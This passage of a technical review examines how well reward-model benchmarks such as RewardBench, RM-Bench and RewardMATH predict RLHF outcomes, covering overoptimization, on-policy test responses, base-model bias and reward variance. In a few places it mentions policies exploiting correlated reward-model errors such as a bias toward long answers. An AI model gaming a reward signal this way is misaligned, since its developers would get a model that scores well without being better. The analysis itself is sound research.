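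A reward model's accuracy may drop only because the transformed text is unlike anything in its training data, so a drop doesn't prove that the model had been using a surface cue. Some transformations are rare in practice, such as putting ten quotation marks around a request. Others are unfair by design, such as labelling each line of the correct program "# bad" and each line of the wrong one "# good". The paraphrases are better evidence about ordinary use, although Llama 3 70B wrote them and may sometimes have changed the meaning.

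Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a prompt x, a response y with a human rating s, and a paraphrase ỹ, its training loss is

$$\big(RM(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(RM(x,y)-RM(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The first term penalises wrong ratings. The second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, weighted by α, which they set to 10. They compared the resulting model with a standard reward model trained without the second term.

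| RewardBench section | Standard, original items | Standard, transformed items | Paraphrase-trained, original items | Paraphrase-trained, transformed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The standard model scores higher on all four sections of the original benchmark, but the paraphrase-trained one scores higher on three of the four after the transformations. Wu and colleagues then used both for best-of-64 sampling and trained policies on the answers each picked. The paraphrase-trained model led to better answers in every setting, and these won up to 59% of comparisons, so RewardBench had ranked the two models in the wrong order. However, Llama 3 70B both wrote the training paraphrases and judged the answers, which could have favoured the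 model trained on those paraphrases.

### One correct solution against nine wrong ones

Including many wrong answers in different styles also makes cues less useful. RewardMATH, which Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, pairs each problem with one correct solution and nine wrong ones from various language models. A language model rewrote the correct human solution, so it no longer stands out by skipping steps. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct solution above all nine others, which would happen 10% of the time with random scores.

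*AceMath* (2024), a paper on models for mathematics, lists scores on both benchmarks for the same set of problems.

| Model | RewardBench mathematics | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 68.5 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 72.5 | 26.0 |

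Having nine wrong solutions instead of one explains only part of the fall in scores. If each of the nine comparisons were as easy for ArmoRM as RewardBench's pairs, and they were independent, it would still get about 89% of the problems right (0.987 to the ninth power). The results from 2025 separate the effect of the number of wrong solutions from the effect of where the solutions came from. ArmoRM's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 67.5% when there was still one wrong solution but both solutions came from language models. It fell further, to 20.5%, when there were nine wrong solutions.

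The lower scores better match how well the reward models pick solutions. *AceMath* had reward models choose among eight solutions to each problem from seven tests. Despite its RewardBench score of 94.9%, InternLM2-7B-Reward chose correctly only 62.5% of the time, while taking the most common answer was correct 65.0% of the time. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B has a much lower RewardBench score but chose correctly 66.2% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which does well on both benchmarks, reached 68.5%.

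RewardMATH also seems to measure mathematical ability. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested eight open language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families as evaluators. It found a correlation of 0.83 between their RewardMATH scores and their scores when solving problems themselves.

### Which designs predict overoptimization?

In a 2025 study, Kim and colleagues compared 16 benchmark designs on the same 500 problems to find which best predicts how well a reward model continues to perform as selection becomes more intense. The designs included versions of RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardMATH.

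For each problem, a policy wrote up to 1,024 solutions. The researchers tracked how often the reward model's pick was correct as the number of solutions grew, and fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for overoptimization. They then calculated

$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here x is the square root of the KL divergence, which grows with the number of solutions, and k is the largest value of x. The curve f shows the improvement when a perfect judge picks, and g shows it when the reward model picks. A γ of 0 means the reward model is as good as the perfect judge, and a γ of 1 means that picking with it improves the result about as little as picking at random.

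γ measures any shortfall from perfect picking, including that of a reward model whose picks never improve, although Kim and colleagues call it the degree of overoptimization. Measuring γ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so predicting it from a small benchmark would save a lot of computing.

The table shows r² for some of the designs, with MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy. Here r² is the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark scores account for.

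| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| Human | One from GPT-4 (RewardBench) | 0.03 |
| Human | One from a random model | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One from GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One from a random model | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, three styles | GPT-4o, three styles (RM-Bench) | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Nine from random models (RewardMATH) | 0.94 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.94 |

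Changing both the correct and the wrong solutions raises r² from 0.03 to 0.82, still with one pair per problem, while changing only one or the other helps little. Kim and colleagues conclude that chosen and rejected responses should be similar apart from correctness, and that a benchmark should compare several chosen and several rejected responses from a range of models. Three versions of the same GPT-4o solution in different styles are a poor substitute for three different solutions, because they all contain the same mistake.

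Kim and colleagues also found that the score that better predicts γ is worse at predicting the results of PPO training. They scored the design with three correct and three wrong solutions in two ways. The strict score gives credit only if every correct solution outscores every wrong one, while the other score is the average over the nine possible pairs. The strict score has an r² of 0.94 with γ and 0.74 with PPO results, compared with 0.89 and 0.83 for the average. The researchers suggest that PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on a perfect ranking. They invoke Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

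The advice not to optimise a benchmark for one kind of use is sensible, but the reversal is weak evidence. It is based on ten reward models whose policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of 500 problems, and each percentage has a standard error of about two points from chance alone. The larger contrast is better supported, because RewardBench's own pairs account for less than 1% of the variation in the same PPO results (own calculation).

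Mathematics suits this method because answers are clearly right or wrong. Kim and colleagues also tried it in coding and safety, with three correct and three wrong responses per prompt, and compared the scores of nine reward models with their best-of-16 results. In coding, the method predicted those results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. In safety, its Spearman correlation with the results was above 0.6 but its r² was not significant, while RM-Bench's scores had a strong negative correlation with the results. A language model judged the safety answers, which makes the safety results less reliable.

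### Natural and requested errors

Even when the same model writes both responses, one correct and one with an error, they can differ in ways unrelated to the error. This may be why reward models in RewardBench 2 spotted errors more easily when a model had been told to make them than when they occurred naturally, since a model told to make a mistake is likely to make a conspicuous one. One of the examples that Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o for RM-Bench was a list of web browsers that included CentOS and Ubuntu, which are operating systems.

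Requested errors can also change the length of an answer. In RM-Bench's chat items, the detailed answers with inserted errors are about 16% longer on average than the correct ones, so even the "normal" comparisons differ in length. In mathematics and coding, where the errors are natural, correct and wrong answers in the same style differ in length by about 3% at most. The Skywork model got 80.0% of the normal comparisons right in chat and 65.9% in mathematics. This fits the finding from RewardBench 2, though mathematics may simply be harder to judge.

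### Do easy pairs still have a use?

People often prefer longer and better organised answers, so a reward model that ignored presentation would be a poor stand-in for human judgement. But presentation shouldn't outweigh a factual error, and the hard comparisons in RM-Bench test whether it does.

Easy pairs are also worth keeping for a practical reason: they catch broken reward models. A reward model that prefers Alpaca 7B's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's is badly flawed. In those pairs, the same answer has both better content and better presentation, so a reward model fails only if it misses both.

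The argument doesn't apply to pairs where a cue can count against a good reward model. With a pass mark of 70% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a developer would have rejected Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was the second best of the 14 reward models in Kim and colleagues' study at picking solutions. The developer would have accepted the oasst model, which scored 95.1% on the pairs but was the worst at picking solutions.

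## Does it matter whose responses the benchmark contains?

Even a pair without surface cues may differ from the pairs a reward model judges in training. A benchmark holds a fixed set of responses from many language models. Those in RewardBench 2, for example, come mostly from 20 models such as Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-4o, none newer than 2024. In training, a reward model scores only on-policy responses, which the current policy writes. These tend to resemble one another because a single model wrote them, and they change as training proceeds. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on off-policy responses, which come from other models, may therefore be misleading.

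### How a different mix of pairs can reverse a ranking

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose every pair of responses is either close or easy, where easy means that one response is clearly worse. Reward model A is better at easy pairs, and reward model B is better at close ones.

| Invented accuracy (%) | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 98 | 90 |
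| Close pairs | 60 | 70 |
| Benchmark with 80% easy pairs | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Training with 20% easy pairs | 67.6 | 74.0 |

A leads by 4.4 points on the benchmark and trails by 6.4 in training, although neither model has changed. If e is the share of easy pairs, the two are equally accurate when

$$98e+60(1-e)=90e+70(1-e)$$

which gives e = 10/18, or about 56%. A ranks first in any mix with more easy pairs than that, and B in any mix with fewer.

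As real training goes on, the reward model probably has to compare closer pairs of responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy's responses to the same prompt grow more alike late in training, and that reward models often give them nearly identical scores.

However, the ranking reverses only because each reward model is better at one kind of pair. If A were better at both, it would come first in every mix. The mismatch therefore matters only if real reward models have different strengths. PPE's results suggest they do, since the reward models it tested changed rank depending on which language model wrote the answers.

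### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

The obvious remedy is to test reward models on the policy's own responses. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) checked whether accuracy then predicts the results better.

Like Gao and colleagues, they used reward models instead of humans to judge true quality. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets, flipping a different share of the labels for each model. Each model served in turn as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations of a standard and a copy. They measured a copy's accuracy as the share of RewardBench pairs on which it agreed with the standard.

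The policy was also Llama 3 8B Instruct. Wen and colleagues improved its answers to 2,733 RewardBench prompts in two ways, with best-of-n sampling from 1,280 answers per prompt and with PPO without a drift penalty. They measured success with what they call the normalised drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR}=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

J is the average score that the standard gives to a policy's answers. The starting policy is $\pi_0$, the policy optimised for the copy is $\pi$, and the policy optimised directly for the standard is $\pi^*$. If the starting policy scores 1.0, optimising for the copy raises the score to 2.5, and optimising directly for the standard raises it to 3.0, the ratio is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. Optimising for the copy therefore achieved three quarters of the improvement that direct optimisation did. A higher ratio is better, despite the name.

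The copies that agreed more with the standard generally led to better results, but the relationship was looser for PPO.

| Relationship between accuracy and outcome | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row shows how well each standard identifies the best of the nine copies. The score is 1 if the most accurate copy by that standard led to the best result, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. Choosing a copy at random would average 0.31 (own calculation), so picking the most accurate one is better than guessing, but it often misses the best.

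### Testing on the policy's own responses

Wen and colleagues then kept RewardBench's prompts but replaced the responses with new ones, all from a single language model. If the mismatch were the main problem, accuracy should predict the outcome best when the responses come from Llama 3 8B, the policy. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Source of the test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
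| RewardBench's original mix | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3 8B (the policy itself) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

For best-of-n, the policy's own responses gave the worst predictions of the five. For PPO they gave the best, but their lead over the original mix was 0.04, less than the standard deviation of about 0.05 between repeated draws of responses. On mean reciprocal rank under PPO, responses from Qwen2 did better than the policy's own. Wen and colleagues conclude that a benchmark may not need responses from the policy to predict well.

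This is good evidence against the simple remedy but weaker evidence against the mismatch, because the test responses came from Llama 3 8B before PPO training, while a reward model used in PPO mostly scores responses from later versions of the policy.

The ten reward models were also unusually similar. They shared a base model and a collection of preference pairs, and differed mainly in how many labels were wrong. Extra label noise probably makes a reward model worse at both easy and close pairs, so changing the mix of pairs would rarely change the ranking. The reward models in PPE's results came from different developers, who used different base models and data, and their ranking did change.

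Shang and colleagues tried another way to bring a test closer to the policy. They kept a fixed set of pairs but gave more weight to those whose responses the policy was likely to write. They had reason to expect an improvement, because they proved for a simplified policy that wrong scores on very improbable responses hardly affect training. Yet the weighting did not consistently help accuracy predict which of their 13 reward models would train the best policy. They infer that improbable responses are not the main reason accuracy predicts so poorly, at least with their data and models.

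Their weights favoured likely responses only mildly, though. To avoid penalising long responses, they used the policy's average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole response. If two responses are each 200 tokens long, and one has an average probability of 0.5 per token and the other 0.4, the first is more than a billion billion times as probable as a whole, but its factor in the weight is only 1.25 times as large. So this result doesn't rule out a larger benefit from a test made entirely of likely responses.

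### Which pairs predict the outcome?

Wen and colleagues found that the quality of the responses mattered more than their source. They collected many responses to each prompt, sorted them by the standard's score, and built tests from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy was most informative when the chosen response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, the best tests paired a chosen response from near the top with a rejected one from the middle.

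They attribute this to how much each method changes the policy. PPO trains it towards responses with high scores, so the reward model has to judge good responses accurately, while best-of-n shifts it less. The explanation for PPO fits the concern about benchmarks full of weak responses. The explanation for best-of-n is less convincing, since choosing the best of 1,280 answers also shifts the output considerably and requires the reward model to judge the answers near the top accurately. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that predicts results well for one method may not contain the right pairs for the other.

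Wen and colleagues also had GPT-4o change some of the test prompts, either by rewording them or by writing new prompts of the same kind. Rewording had little effect for best-of-n, but for PPO the correlation with the outcome fell steadily as they reworded a larger share of the prompts.

They also found that, for best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with the results on mathematics, while accuracy on other subjects had a correlation of at most 0.34. A developer who wants better mathematics answers from best-of-n should therefore look at the mathematics score.

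The same advice fails for PPO, where accuracy on mathematics correlated at only 0.15 with results on mathematics, lower than for any other subject. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO because every update changes the whole policy. In best-of-n, picking an answer to one prompt doesn't affect the others.

More responses per prompt also helped. With two responses per prompt, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.635 with best-of-n results and 0.642 with PPO results. With five, which form ten pairs, the correlations rose to 0.656 and 0.671. These gains are small, but the predictions also varied less between repeated draws, with the standard deviation falling from about 0.04 to 0.015 for best-of-n and from about 0.05 to 0.02 for PPO.

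Five responses cost more to collect and label than two, so Wen and colleagues made two fairer comparisons. When they held the total number of responses constant, adding responses to each prompt generally worked better than adding prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test grew. When they held the number of human comparisons constant, using simulated annotators who sometimes made mistakes, extra responses still helped for best-of-n but did not help significantly for PPO. For the same budget, benchmarks with four or more responses per prompt may therefore be a better guide to best-of-n than to PPO.

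Changing the measure made less difference. Wen and colleagues calculated nine statistics from the five responses, and most predicted the outcome about as well as accuracy did. The exception was expected calibration error, which compares a reward model's confidence with how often it is right. Its correlation with the outcome was 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

### How far can a synthetic standard be trusted?

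When a reward model stands in for human judgement, true quality can be measured exactly, but only because it is defined as whatever that model prefers. Nine of the ten reward models used as standards were trained on partly flipped labels, if the experiment included one model trained on unflipped labels, as its charts indicate. The copies were also more closely related to the standard than any reward model is to a human judge.

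The choice of standard changed some of the results. Drawing more answers in best-of-n hardly ever lowered true quality when the unflipped reward model was the standard. When the standard had learned from 15% flipped labels, true quality eventually declined for nearly all the copies, including some with similar accuracy to copies that had caused no decline under the first standard. Accuracy alone was therefore not enough to predict whether drawing more answers would lower true quality.

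Wen and colleagues also made imperfect reward models in other ways. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same data, and separately trained ten reward models on different amounts of data. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well for those ten, possibly because they were so similar in accuracy. The correlation of 0.75 thus depends partly on how widely the reward models differ, as it did for Malik and colleagues' sample.

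They also tested public reward models, using every model to pick the best of 32 answers to each MT-Bench question and having GPT-4o grade the picks. Higher RewardBench scores went with better grades, but reward models with similar scores could get noticeably different grades. GPT-4o isn't a human judge either, but it isn't closely related to the reward models being tested.

The PPO results are less stable than they appear in the tables. Most developers use a drift penalty, so Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with several penalties.

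| Drift penalty (β) | Spearman correlation | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

A moderate penalty made the overall order more predictable, but it made the most accurate reward model less likely to produce the best policy. The top row uses the same reward models and zero penalty as the main experiment, yet its correlation is 0.48 instead of 0.61, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. That 0.13 gap is larger than any difference in the PPO results between the policy's own responses and the other sources. The safest reading is that any benefit from testing on the policy's own responses was too small for this experiment to detect.

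All ten reward models in the main experiment were also trained from the policy's starting model, so the experiment could not show the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found in PPO, or any tendency of reward models to favour responses from related models.

### Do reward models prefer text from their own base model?

Researchers had already found that generative judges favour their own writing. Malik and colleagues looked for a similar preference in scalar reward models. They used reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen to score eight language models' responses to each of 977 prompts.

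Scores from different reward models are not directly comparable, so the team converted them into ranks from first to eighth for each prompt. They then compared the average ranks that the three families of reward model gave to each language model's responses. A language model that writes good answers should rank high with every family, so its quality can't explain why one family ranks it higher than another.

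Each family ranked responses from its own base model, or from close relatives, slightly higher than the other families did, and the difference was statistically significant. Training data also mattered. Reward models trained on the Tulu mix, which includes Tulu's own responses, ranked Tulu's responses higher than models trained on the Skywork data did. But the preference for the base model's responses remained within each dataset.

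A benchmark score can mislead when a reward model favors responses from the model family it was built on. If most chosen responses came from Llama models and most rejected ones from Qwen, a reward model built on Llama would gain points without being a better judge. Malik and colleagues therefore used responses from many models in most parts of RewardBench 2.

The distortion is probably small when one response is clearly better. For the factuality questions, Malik and colleagues compared sets in which one model wrote all four responses with sets that mixed several models. Neither kind was clearly harder, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. A slight preference can change the verdict only when the two scores are already close, so it should matter more on close pairs, which Malik and colleagues did not examine separately.

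Much of a reward model's preference for its base model's style should cancel out in training. If the reward model adds half a point to every response in that style, and the policy writes all its responses that way, the differences between their scores stay the same. The preference would affect training only if some of the policy's responses were more strongly in that style than others. So the preference alone is not enough to explain why mismatched reward models did so badly in PPO.

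*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows that a base model can also influence which ideas a reward model prefers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied ten leading reward models from RewardBench, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to each of 54 questions, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

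Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", relatively high, while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In an earlier comparison of two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based model ranked "Freedom" first and the Gemma-based model ranked "Love" first. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models assign to these words, before any preference training. The difference also persisted in reward models they trained themselves with identical data and settings for both families.

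One-word answers about values are very different from ordinary responses, and the study doesn't measure how much the split affects accuracy. But the study makes Malik and colleagues' result easier to understand. Preference training adjusts a language model that already assigns higher probability to some text than to other text, and apparently leaves part of that tendency in place.

### What happens when the policy drifts?

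A benchmark built from the starting policy's responses would still go out of date during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more preference data may not solve this. A reward model can't match human judgement perfectly everywhere, so training makes it most accurate on the kinds of response in its data. Even with unlimited data from the starting policy, the reward model that best fits those responses is generally not the one that best fits what the policy writes later.

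They illustrate this with a toy problem in which the policy chooses a point on a plane and a reward model with only four hidden units estimates how good the point is. The reward model's accuracy was high on points from the starting policy but fell quickly on points from later policies. The true quality of the chosen points first improved and then got worse.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on its old pairs from time to time, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

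$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response has become four times as probable and the rejected one half as probable, the pair counts double. No new labels are needed. In the toy problem, three rounds brought the policy close to the best possible result.

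The method also worked for language models, with Skywork's 8B reward model as the standard of true quality. A small model that summarised forum posts beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% with the new method.

But drift in the reward model's accuracy may explain only part of that gain. The method also changes the drift penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the starting one. In a separate run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights were also nearly equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. This turns a ratio of a million into about 1.014. The experiments show that the method works better than ordinary PPO, but not that fixing an outdated reward model is the main reason.

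Huang and colleagues instead update the reward model throughout training. Their reward model also receives the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers computed as the policy processes a response. After each round, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt become a new training pair, with the reward model's own scores as the label.

They compared this with a frozen reward model and with one that updated only its final scoring layer and did not use the hidden states. The table gives win rates after RLOO training, corrected for length in the chat test.

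| Reward model during training | Chat (Llama 3 8B), % | Summaries (Pythia 2.8B), % |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Scoring layer updated | 31.0 | 66.9 |
| Full method with hidden states | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Simply updating the reward model helped a little in chat but made summarisation worse. That makes sense, because a reward model that overrates a response will also label it as the better one, and training on that label reinforces the mistake. The full method did better on both tasks, but it gives the reward model new information as well as new pairs, so the results don't isolate the effect of updating the reward model as the policy changes.

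Huang and colleagues' accuracy figures don't measure how well the reward model judges the drifting policy's responses either. The updated model was right on 78.6% of held-out pairs, up from 72.3%, but those pairs come from the UltraFeedback dataset, not from the policy. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes another way to improve a reward model with on-policy responses, but it also evaluates the result on fixed data, using six benchmarks that include RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

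*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured this more directly. It used a judge to train Qwen3-1.7B on questions with known answers, so it could check the judge's score for all 25,600 responses in each run. Each score is the judge's probability that the response is correct. These probabilities differed from the true rate of correct answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for another judge built on the same model.

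The gap between reward and truth stayed flat throughout the run, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. So a reward model doesn't necessarily become unreliable as the policy changes. But the policy was small and the questions had definite answers. The more reliable judge also improved the policy less than its scores might suggest, because for some groups of responses neither judge gave the policy much to learn from.

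Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the same check requires human labels or a separate judge. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends watching for changes in the spread of scores and for responses that earn unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks. It also recommends testing the trained policy with something other than the reward model that trained it. A developer could also label a few hundred response pairs from several stages of a trial run. Wen and colleagues' PPO results suggest taking those pairs from the better half of the policy's responses and from the prompts the real run will use.

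## Why can an accurate reward model still train a policy badly?

Accuracy measures only how often a reward model puts two answers in the right order, even when a developer tests it on the policy's own answers to the prompts that training will use. For one idealised kind of reward model, that is enough to predict how much the policy's answers will improve. Real reward models differ from it in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

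### When accuracy is enough

In the ideal case, an answer's score r is its true quality q plus random noise z. Quality and noise both follow bell curves, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$, and the noise is unrelated to the quality. When a developer selects or trains for high scores, part of the gain in score comes from better answers and the rest from lucky noise. The share that is real is

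$$d=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_z^2}$$

If d is 0.5, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better than average.

Accuracy depends only on d. Imagine plotting many pairs of answers, with the gap in quality on one axis and the gap in noise on the other, each in units of its own spread. The points form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction. The reward model gets a pair wrong when the noise favours the worse answer by more than the quality favours the better one. Those pairs fill two opposite wedges of the cloud, each with an angle of $\arccos\sqrt{d}$. The wedges therefore contain a share $\arccos(\sqrt{d})/\pi$ of all pairs, which leaves

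$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 60% gives a d of only 0.10, while 75% gives 0.50 and 90% gives about 0.90. Accuracy would then be an ideal way to rank reward models, because the more accurate one would always produce the larger real gain in best-of-n sampling. Choosing from more samples would never make the answers worse, since the same share of every further gain in score would be real.

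Wen and colleagues expressed this relation as an integral, which they solved numerically and plotted. They estimated d for their own reward models under best-of-n sampling and found that some departed from the curve. With some reward models, true quality also eventually fell, which can't happen in the ideal case.

Real reward models make correlated errors. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, its errors all favor length, and a policy can learn to exploit them. Accuracy reflects how many pairs such errors reverse, but not how easily a policy can find the overrated answers.

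### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can also train a policy badly even if it ranks every response correctly. PPO, GRPO and RLOO are policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy in the direction that raises its average score fastest. The size of the adjustment depends on how far apart the scores are, but accuracy only measures whether they are in the right order.

Take a policy that can give only two answers, A and B, and chooses A with probability p. The policy stores one adjustable number for each answer, and the difference between them determines p. The slope of the average score with respect to A's number is

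$$p(1-p)(r_A-r_B)$$

If p is 0.5 and one reward model scores A one point above B, the slope is 0.25. If another scores A only 0.01 points above B, the slope is 0.0025, so the first step is one hundredth as large. With a learning rate of 1, that step raises the probability of A from 50% to 62.2% under the first model and to 50.1% under the second. Both reward models have an accuracy of 100%.

Razin and colleagues measure separation with reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score for the prompt. In the example it is $p(1-p)(r_A-r_B)^2$, or 0.25 for the first reward model and 0.000025 for the second. Reward variance also depends on the policy. If the policy gives answer A only 1% of the time, the slope falls to about 0.01 even with a gap of one point.

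### Three theorems

Razin and colleagues prove three results about this effect. All three assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, but real training estimates gradients from a few sampled answers.

One theorem covers any language model that chooses its next token in the usual way, by turning a list of numbers into probabilities. It sets a minimum time for the average reward on a prompt to rise by a given amount. That minimum is proportional to

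$$\left(\text{average reward variance at the start}\right)^{-1/3}$$

so a reward variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time 10 times longer. The theorem applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. It also rules out a slow start followed by a quick recovery, because the quantities that could make the gradient grow are small too. But it gives only a minimum, so high reward variance doesn't guarantee fast training. The minimum also shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length, which makes it a poor guide to how long a real run will take.

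The other two theorems assume a simpler policy, with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer to every prompt. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to improve true quality, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training improves it quickly. The accurate model ranks all the answers correctly but gives them nearly identical scores, while the inaccurate one scores a very good answer far above the rest and ranks the rest wrongly. A more general version of the result holds for almost any two accuracy levels, measured on any mix of answer pairs, so measuring accuracy on the policy's own answers doesn't avoid the problem.

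The last theorem concerns two groups of starting policies with the same average quality. One reward model trains the first group quickly and the second arbitrarily slowly, and another does the reverse, so no single ranking of these reward models would be right for both groups. This can happen, for example, when each reward model rewards a different good answer and each group of policies is likely to give only one of the two.

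The theorems prove that such reward models can exist, not that ordinary training produces them.

### Testing the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy

Razin and colleagues therefore trained reward models that differed in accuracy and reward variance. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that they had first trained on example answers. They used ArmoRM in place of human judgement.

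Five reward models were trained on the same 33,135 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The share of prompts with on-policy training pairs varied by model, from 100% to 0%. For the other prompts, the pairs came from UltraFeedback's own responses. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs.

They made a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the policy training prompts. It still ordered every pair of responses correctly, but it gave all responses to any one of those prompts almost the same score. They put all the reward models on a common scale and ran RLOO three times with each.

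| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Place by true improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 | 6 |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5 |

The last column gives the order after the first epoch. No other order fits the published rank correlations (own calculation). An epoch in this experiment covers half of the training prompts.

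As the share of on-policy pairs fell from 100% to 0%, off-policy accuracy rose from 0.630 to 0.762, while on-policy accuracy and reward variance both fell. The reward model with no on-policy pairs improved the policy least, even though a benchmark made of other models' answers would have ranked it first among the five ordinary reward models. The perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken scores improved the policy second least.

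This experiment used ArmoRM's score as the measure of true quality. Yet in the first couple of epochs, training with another reward model raised that score faster than training with unaltered ArmoRM, whose reward variance was only 0.256.

Across the six reward models, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality. The correlation was −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. However, Razin and colleagues ran four variations with a smaller policy, and reward variance was a much weaker predictor of that improvement in those.

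| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled differently | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as the true standard | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

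With six reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation for reward variance alone exceeds this threshold only in the first experiment. The correlation for the combined measure, an average of reward variance and accuracy, exceeds it in the first two and falls just short in the third. In the last experiment, the five ordinary reward models had similar reward variances, so there was little difference for the measure to detect.

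The artificial reward model also lowers the correlations for accuracy, because it has perfect accuracy but a poor result. On-policy accuracy and reward variance rank the five ordinary reward models in the Pythia-2.8B experiment in the same order, so either could explain the results. The experiment is good evidence that perfect accuracy isn't sufficient, but weaker evidence that reward variance is a better guide than accuracy for ordinary reward models.

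### Why the combination works better

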